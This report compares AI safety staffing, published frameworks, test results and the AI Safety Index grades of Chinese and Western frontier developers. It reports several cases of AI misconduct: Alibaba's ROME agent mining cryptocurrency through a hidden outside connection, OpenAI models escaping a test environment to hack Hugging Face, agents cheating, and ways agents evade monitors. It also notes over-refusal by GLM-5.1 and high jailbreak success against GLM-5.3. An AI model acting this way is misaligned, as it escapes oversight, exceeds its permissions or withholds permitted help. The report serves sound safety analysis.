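| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | Safety and alignment | 18 |
| AInauten | Preventing misuse, including weapons, scams and cybercrime | 32 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI safety, policy and security | 39 |
| *What frontier AI labs are actually building* | Safety and alignment, plus trust and safety | 66 |

The counts come from different dates, but the definitions clearly affect them too. For Google DeepMind, the count comparable to the first one in the table is 6 openings, while 80,000 Hours lists 28.

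At Western companies, "trust and safety" teams enforce the company's rules on users, so their work overlaps with both safety engineering and content work. OpenAI had 58 trust and safety openings in May and Anthropic had 48. The boundary between this work and frontier safety can be unclear. Anthropic's openings for misuse analysts included specialists in nuclear weapons and in financial scams. A nuclear specialist who decides which questions a model should refuse is working on a frontier risk, even if the job looks like content moderation. OpenAI was also advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000, which clearly counts as a frontier safety job.

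### Which numbers can be compared?

Comparing the 200 people at OpenAI with a Chinese company's ten advertised posts would be unfair, because the first figure is existing staff and the second is openings. The estimate of 62 people at Zhipu assumes that the company puts as much effort into safety as Anthropic does, so it can't be used as evidence that it does.

Comparing the share of staff who work on safety is fairer than comparing totals, because the companies differ so much in size. Zhipu, with 1,094 employees, would need only 37 people working on safety to match the 3.4 percent average of the four companies in Olson's count. The shares vary widely among those four, since xAI's safety team is tiny.

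Content and compliance staff need a separate comparison, but there is too little evidence to make one. Companies also divide this work differently between employees and contractors. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for people to produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labellers and tended to outsource the work. Counting only permanent staff would make xAI's labelling workforce look larger than the others' even if all four companies used the same number of labellers.

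Epoch AI's June 23 snapshot is probably the best available basis for a comparison. It includes job postings from the six Chinese companies and from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Someone could sort the safety jobs at all ten into the three rings by the same rules and compare each ring's share of technical postings.

Such a comparison would still leave out experience. In their technical postings, the American companies asked for an average of at least 5.5 years of experience, compared with 1.6 years for the Chinese companies. Part of the gap comes from counting campus jobs as requiring no experience, but among postings with a stated figure, the averages were still 5.5 and 3.4 years. Two safety teams of ten could therefore differ considerably in what they can do, especially in frontier research, where a new graduate may need a senior colleague to choose the problem.

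## How does their safety effort compare with that of Western developers?

Nobody has counted safety staff at Chinese and Western developers by the same method, so a comparison has to use other evidence, such as published rules, test results, research papers and accounts of incidents. Western developers also differ too much to serve as a single standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more safety work than Meta, and Meta publishes far more than xAI or France's Mistral.

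The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest comparison. The institute, an American non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are the only Chinese companies included, so the index has no grades for ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun. The table uses the institute's evidence, plus two Chinese items from August and September.

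| Measure | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, Mistral | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework (latest version) | Anthropic, April 2026; OpenAI, April 2025; Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Meta, April 2026; xAI, August 2025; Mistral, none | None |
| Dangerous-capability tests at launch | All three tested for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and deception | Meta tested the same areas; xAI left out AI research; Mistral published none | None for DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max; Zhipu published cyber tests for GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
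| Outside testers before release | All three | Several for Meta; none known for xAI or Mistral | None for GLM-5; none known for the others |
| Papers on extreme risks, 2023 to May 2026 | 46, 28 and 40 | 9, 0 and 0 | 4, 0 and 0 |
| Monitoring of internal use | OpenAI monitors its coding agents; the other two have published plans | Meta plans regular risk reports; nothing public from the others | Zhipu described its monitoring in a survey (2026); nothing public from the others |
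| Incident reports | Anthropic on spies using Claude Code (2025); OpenAI regularly on misuse | Mistral confirmed a security breach (May 2026) | Alibaba on an agent that mined cryptocurrency (2025); DeepSeek on agents that cheat (September 2026) |
| Content safety (HELM Safety, May 2026; maximum 1) | 0.96, 0.97 and 0.87 | xAI 0.87; Mistral 0.67; no score for Meta | 0.98, 0.80 and 0.81 |

### Safety frameworks and launch tests

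Western safety frameworks link test results to precautions. OpenAI's, for example, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level for one of them needs certain safeguards. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out stronger safeguards.

The company reports its findings in a system card published with the model. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI rated the model High for both biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI did not rate it Critical for cyberattacks because the model couldn't build a complete working attack on well-protected real-world software by itself.

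Other Western companies vary widely. Meta concluded that, without safeguards, its model Muse Spark might substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and released it with safeguards it judged sufficient. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 gives test scores but no risk level, even though the scores for deception and manipulation had worsened. Mistral published no such tests for Mistral Large 3.

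Zhipu published a cybersecurity score for GLM-5 as evidence of the model's skill, not as part of a risk assessment. It later decided to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risks, which was closer to what the leading American companies do.

Even the leading companies have gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine companies had independent experts review its safety evaluations or ran a human uplift trial on the model the index covered. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely, while Meta's finished before its staff were doing so. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models.

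### How the index grades companies

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi of Beijing, read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They decide how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute converts the letters to numbers (C− is 1.7, D− is 0.7 and F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. A company apparently needs at least 0.7 to avoid an F, so xAI failed narrowly with 0.65.

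| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
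| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba are only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are furthest behind on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. The Chinese companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control, but so did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

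The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given all three Chinese companies higher scores, with Zhipu at 1.12, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba at 0.98. xAI's score fell almost as far as DeepSeek's, while Meta's rose. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer between editions, so Alibaba's drop of 0.11 means little, but DeepSeek's score more than halved.

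No newer edition appears to have come out by early December, so the summer grades do not reflect GLM-5.3's staged release or the outside assessment that DeepSeek commissioned. Attitudes may also be changing. Thorbecke argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 1, 2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

### Documents, surveys and Chinese law

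The institute relies mainly on what companies publish. It acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice, and that it has to assume the companies' statements are true.

A 35-question survey fills some of the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't respond can lose marks on that indicator and also on others where its answers would have supplied missing information.

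The index also lists survey answers about emergency planning under Alibaba's name, apparently by mistake. They include a claim of a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Alibaba returned no survey, so the answers probably came from Zhipu. Reviewers credited Zhipu with some incident-response systems, but they may have credited Alibaba too.

Companies get some credit for obeying Chinese law. For each domain, reviewers receive a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and policies and choose how much weight to give it. For example, the institute marked all three Chinese companies "yes" on labelling AI-generated content because the national standard requires labels. It found no text watermarks at Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Mistral. The Chinese companies also gained a little in the frameworks domain for signing the industry pledge, though one reviewer dismissed such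 pledges as generic. The institute says the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, but nobody can calculate how many points this added.

Other indicators suit Western companies better. One covers reporting to the G7, of which China is not a member, and another covers signing a European Union code of practice. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and China has no system for protecting people who report AI safety problems. The lack of legal protection only partly excuses the Chinese companies, which could write their own whistleblowing policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one, so most of the Western companies also fall short.

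### Where Chinese companies match or pass Western ones

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max came first on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark covering harms such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, excluding a discrimination test on which it got zero, possibly because the marking software didn't recognise its answers. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 came first on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies forbid. It refused 94 percent, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.5 and 40 percent for Mistral's model. Some of these refusals may reflect excessive caution, since GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model balances harmlessness with helpfulness.

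GLM-5.1 also did well on MASK, which measures how readily a model lies under pressure. It scored 15.8 (lower is better), compared with 9.9 for GPT-5.5, 17.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 53.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32.6, also better than Gemini.

All three Chinese models refused at most 2 percent of dangerous virology questions, about the same as Gemini and Mistral's model. GPT-5.5 refused 16 percent, Grok 4.3 about 56 percent and Opus 4.7 about 58 percent.

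The Chinese companies did better than Meta and xAI on current harms partly because of scandals at those two companies. Reviewers marked Meta down over child safety, after a New Mexico jury's finding led to $375 million in penalties, and xAI because people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. DeepSeek also had a serious failure in 2025, when researchers at the security company Wiz found more than a million of its records, including users' chats, open to anyone online. DeepSeek closed the database within about half an hour but never replied to Wiz.

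### Weaker promises and gaps in monitoring

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and now commits to delays only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what several developers do, and that strict precautions by one company alone could be counterproductive.

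Other companies have softened their wording too. Google DeepMind's first framework said it "would" pause development if its safeguards weren't ready. The second said it "may", and the third dropped the commitment. In April 2026 Meta replaced an instruction to stop at the most dangerous level with one to continue with safeguards. OpenAI still promises to halt development at its Critical threshold, but it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

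Outsiders could spot these retreats because the companies had published the earlier versions. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had no published pause rule to weaken.

Monitoring is similar. OpenAI uses a reasoning model to read its internal coding agents' conversations, including their reasoning, and report suspicious actions. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported several ways an agent could avoid this monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement-learning runs, though it has since begun monitoring the runs of its most capable models. The public knows about this serious gap because OpenAI gave outside testers deep access for three weeks.

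During a training run at Alibaba, an experimental agent called ROME explored the company's internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba learned of this from its firewall, not from the researchers running the training. It described the incident in a research paper, and the index's reviewers thought the company had dealt with the problem properly.

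### Less work, less publishing or different risks?

Chinese companies may do less safety work than Western ones, publish less of it, or concentrate on different risks. The evidence is strongest that they publish less. Zhipu told the institute that it keeps logs of internal model use for at least 30 days, checks all of that use for abnormal activity, and watches for suspicious outputs as they appear. It also said it had an internal strategy for existential risk. The institute found no public plan for any of this, so without the survey Zhipu would have appeared to have none. Alibaba and DeepSeek could have similar systems.

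SemiAnalysis counted safety results only for Chinese developers, so its count, which China Economic Review summarised, can't show how large the difference in publishing is between them and Western developers.

There is also some direct evidence that Chinese developers do less safety work. Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM-5, so it wasn't just keeping the results private. The paper counts are weaker evidence for this. A company with a large frontier-safety team would probably have published something in more than three years, but the institute's list excludes work on ordinary content safety and ends before DeepSeek's September paper on cheating agents. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu therefore probably do less frontier-safety work than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. There is no good reason to think they do less than Mistral, and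 the comparison with xAI is close.

The index and China's content rules cover different risks. The index has no indicator for sampling training data, checking annotators' work or preparing a filing, all of which the rules require. A Chinese company could employ hundreds of people on these tasks and still get an F for risk assessment.

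## Why is there a gap in frontier safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the safety gap between China and the United States. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, argued in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that much of the American advantage in safeguards would disappear without them. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but Concordia AI in Beijing and FAR.AI, a research group that tests how easily attackers can get past safeguards, both found the two companies' models the hardest to misuse.

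So part of the question is why Chinese companies resemble xAI or Mistral more than Anthropic. Causes found only in China, such as political censorship, can't fully explain this.

### Rules about content

One common explanation is that Chinese companies work on the risks their regulators ask about. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, reported that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance duty rather than a research priority (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information.

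Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that companies find it hard to prioritize preventing a catastrophe that may never happen when a politically sensitive answer can endanger their business this year. Senior officials have similar priorities. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six categories of AI risk in September 2026, he began with political security. One of his examples was a fake video of a senior leader that causes unrest.

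Labenz suggests that companies also see setting standards as the government's job. They talk to regulators every week, sometimes every day, and might seem to overstep if they published their own safety frameworks. This could explain why Zhipu and MiniMax never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. But both companies already knew their regulators when they made that promise, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025 without any known trouble.

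Content rules explain why Chinese companies do so much work on content safety better than they explain why those companies do so little frontier safety work. If the rules were the main cause of the gap, companies free of them should do better, but Mistral and xAI, which don't file anything with the CAC, both failed the *AI Safety Index*. Labenz also found that Chinese companies thought they had largely solved content safety and were now worrying about agents.

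### Following the frontier

Companies behind the frontier may see less danger in their own models. Labenz's impression was that some Chinese start-ups reason as Meta did when it published its Llama models. On this reasoning, by the time they reach a given level of ability, a comparable American model has been public for about a year, and people have had time to jailbreak it without anything terrible happening. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics institute, told Thompson (2026) for *How China Thinks About AI* that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security.

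This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for chatbots of ordinary ability. It is less so for an open-weight model, because experience with a filtered, closed model is weak evidence of what people will do with an unfiltered copy.

There may also never have been a year of public experience. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders because the model could build complete attacks by itself. Within five months, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too.

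Developers behind the frontier can't rely entirely on safety research from the leading companies. DeepSeek can copy a published training method, but it can't learn from tests of Claude whether its own agent disables shutdown software.

### Chips and staff

In May 2026 technicians at Moonshot told visitors that AI safety research was "overrated", according to China Chatbot. They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their models because the company had so little computing power. If they meant that their models would stay too weak to be dangerous, this is the follower's argument again.

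Several people told Graylin that developers short of chips are more likely to test their models poorly, and that American export controls therefore make Chinese models less safe. The shortage is real, and journalists quoted in Uren (2026), *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, heard about it from nearly every AI researcher they met on a tour of Chinese laboratories. But companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument.

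A shortage of computing power explains only some of the missing work. Repeating a large training run to find out where a model learned to deceive people takes a lot of computing power, but testing a finished model takes much less, and writing a safety framework takes almost none. China Chatbot reports that some companies with plenty of computing power have the same habit of putting problems off until later.

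Small staffs are a better excuse for MiniMax than for Alibaba or ByteDance.

### Open weights

A company that publishes its model's weights may decide that refusal training is wasted effort because people who run the model themselves can get around it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, noted this weakness in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests. Simple methods can be enough. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so an independent repeat of these tests would be useful.

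But open release should lead to more testing beforehand, since a company can't recall weights once it has published them. Meta had a safety policy and tested its Llama models before publishing them. Chinese developers that keep their weights closed haven't done much frontier-safety work either. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and it set up its new safety department only in October 2026.

Official attitudes may matter more than the technical problem. Chinese regulators mostly oversee services. People told Labenz that models with trillions of parameters are too large for a disturbed person to run on a laptop. Officials also seem confident that they could order cloud companies to stop running a dangerous model. That might work inside China, but other governments have much less control over their networks. China Chatbot reports that a Chinese policy expert, when asked whether open-source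 AI was a worry, paused, said no, and talked about its benefits to poorer countries.

### What founders and officials say

The simplest explanation for the gap, disbelief in powerful AI or its risks, doesn't fit Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie. In July 2026 he told employees that the company would put research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, ahead of short-term sales. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists his four priorities: long-running tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". He also named interpretability as a major direction for safety research.

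Tang wants to build self-training models, which are among the systems that safety researchers fear most, and also to guard against their dangers. He has since said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation, Thorbecke reports.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public and is not known to have made a comparable statement about frontier risks. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that he wants to build AGI. Despite his public silence on these risks, DeepSeek reportedly runs internal tests for them without publishing the results, and it paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro.

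Some Chinese technologists distrust American warnings about AI but don't think it is harmless. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely read post about a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else gets weak versions. He especially didn't want Anthropic to be in control. He wrote that slowing his own work would achieve nothing, because other companies would build the same systems. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive and that some dismissed the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism.

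Someone who thinks like Liu will oppose an American-led slowdown and want to publish weights. China's foreign ministry made a similar objection that month, when it called Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown "fearmongering". But Liu's argument gives no reason to skip testing a model before publishing it. Labenz heard second-hand that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western plot, but he met nobody who said so. Executives at one large technology company, who wanted to impress him, insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks and said they used an AI agent to prepare daily reports on the American safety debate.

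Officials' beliefs are harder to determine. President Xi's July speech at the Shanghai conference contained his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant this in the way safety researchers do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans tend to judge every new event by whether AGI is near, while China's leaders haven't started from the conclusion that it is.

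### Scientists outside the companies

Several eminent Chinese scientists have taken severe risks from AI seriously for years. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, discussed the possibility in 2015 that machines might surpass the human brain. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models, though he later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks.

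These scientists are probably not just performing for foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that its sources are mostly in Chinese, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences. But some of the speakers have other motives. Zhang Bo, for example, is also chief scientist of the security company RealAI.

Their concern has not reliably led to research, even at their own institutions. Logogram finds that the Beijing Academy has not been a major producer of safety research, despite Huang's warnings. These scientists have weaker ties to companies. After meeting staff at several developers, China Chatbot's author doubted that senior university scientists such as Andrew Yao spoke for the businesses.

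The American safety field began with small non-profits, supported by a few wealthy donors, that worked on the subject when most academics thought it eccentric. China has no comparable non-profit sector, so universities do most of the safety work there, and their professors tend to follow conventional careers. One professor who had published a lot on AI safety was surprised to hear from Labenz that Americans discuss the probability of human extinction over lunch.

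A related explanation is that universities train safety researchers whom the companies don't hire. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, such as where the graduates go or how many safety jobs the companies advertise. But Chinese output of frontier-safety papers has grown from a few a month in 2023 to more than 50 a month in 2026. Tsinghua also launched an AI safety hub in July 2026, with speakers naming research centres in Berkeley and London as examples to follow. If companies still employ few specialists, weak demand is therefore a more likely reason than a shortage of trained people.

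### How much is only a lack of publication?

Some of the gap would disappear if Chinese companies published all their safety work, including DeepSeek's unpublished tests. According to Labenz, Concordia AI reviewed ten major Chinese companies and found that five had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, although not for every release. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's much lower figure of 3.6 percent, which counts releases, because a company needs only one published evaluation to be among the five.

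Secrecy explains much of the difference in published frameworks, reports and papers, but much less of the difference in how models respond to attacks. If Zhipu had done excellent but unpublished work on GLM-5.3's safeguards, simple attacks should have failed more often when outsiders tested the model.

### The same rules, but different conduct

Zhipu and Moonshot are both start-ups that publish weights, need more chips and answer to the same regulators, but they handled two 2026 releases differently. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, shortly after launching the model, and did not publicly cite safety as a reason for the wait. A month later, Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities.

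An explanation that applies equally to every Chinese company can't account for this difference. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, and Tang had made safety governance a priority in his letter a month before the delay. GLM-5.3 was also better at hacking than K3. Any of these could have mattered, but two companies are too few to tell which did.

Labenz thought that the large internet companies did more safety work than the start-ups because they had more to lose. Tencent fits this pattern. In November it published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, and Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to do so. Zhipu, a start-up, is an exception because it took a costly precaution before any of the large companies is known to have taken one.

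Company culture may explain part of the variation, as China Chatbot's author suggested it does for political censorship. But an informal, research-minded culture doesn't by itself produce an interest in safety. The technicians who called safety research overrated worked at Moonshot, one of the most research-oriented companies on the tour.

### 2026 as a test

The explanations predict different behavior from companies once their models approach the frontier. In 2026 their models did so in one important area, cybersecurity. After testing GLM-5.3, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

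| Proposed cause of the gap | What should happen as models catch up | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules take up the effort | Little change until regulators impose new duties | Companies changed before any new duty on frontier risks |
| Followers see little danger | More caution, starting where models have caught up | Several of the changes concerned hacking |
| Too few chips and staff | Little change, especially at start-ups | Zhipu acted first, despite its size |
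| Open weights make safeguards pointless | Companies skip safeguards or stop publishing weights | Zhipu added weak safeguards; Alibaba kept its flagship closed |
| Leaders don't believe in the risks | Change only if leaders change their minds | Xi and Tang both spoke of severe risks in July |
| Companies do the work but don't publish it | More reports, but no change in the models or releases | Companies published more and also changed models and releases |

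The follower explanation fits the evidence best because it predicts both when the changes happened and the area where they began. The chip shortage fits worst, since companies made these changes while chips were still scarce, but it may still explain why they do so little expensive research.

The test is less decisive than it looks in the table, because several causes changed at once and only a handful of companies acted. Some of their changes may also be shallow, as the attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards suggest.

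### Why did the companies act?

For Zhipu, the best-supported cause is the model's own test results. The company cited the model's hacking skills as the reason for the delay a month before CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments of GLM-5.3. The announcement did follow a run of alarming incidents elsewhere, including one in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems.

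ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu launched a service for finding software vulnerabilities alongside the model. Saying that a model is almost too good at hacking to release is also an effective advertisement for such a service.

Outside criticism is a more plausible cause at Moonshot. The company restricted offensive hacking within about three months of the British and American government report on K3. Thorbecke adds that it reduced the cyber capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The timing fits this explanation, but Moonshot could equally have acted on its own tests or on advice from officials.

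Public criticism was growing inside China too. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University that tested five leading open-weight models. It found early forms of the abilities a model would need to escape human control. SemiAnalysis's count of missing safety results appeared in October, shortly before Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's outside assessment. The card and the assessment must have taken time to prepare, so the count is unlikely to have prompted either.

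Foreign customers were in a position to press Chinese developers on safety. Text chatbots and assistants earn little in China, and Graylin found that demand from abroad had become the developers' main source of growth. A foreign bank choosing a model may well ask for a safety report, and Tencent's system card uses a format that Western buyers know. However, there is no direct evidence that customers asked for any of the changes.

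Regulators imposed no new duty based on a model's capabilities, but they often hinted that they might. Xi's speech came before Zhipu's delay. TC260's new framework and the promise of AI legislation came after the delay but before the steps by Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Uren predicted in July that the Communist Party would eventually restrict very capable open models because some people would use them for hacking that embarrassed the Party. A company that expected such restrictions might act early to keep its freedom to publish.

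Competition now seems to both hinder and encourage safety work. In May, China Chatbot found that it was pressing companies to release agents as fast as possible. By December, Thorbecke was describing safety as a new area of competition between Chinese and American developers. Businesses won't trust an agent that deletes files or leaks passwords, so a safer one should sell better. That incentive is much weaker for dangers that ordinary customers don't notice, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens or its tendency to deceive testers. Tencent's outside tests for frontier risks are an early sign that companies may go further than their customers require.

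Chinese models may fall behind again, which would be the next test of the follower explanation. Chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation could leave them up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth as the country's view of its technological position has changed, so officials might relax as well as companies. The follower explanation will look stronger if the companies drop their new precautions when the gap widens. If they keep them, customers, expected regulation or the founders' convictions probably matter more than that explanation allows.
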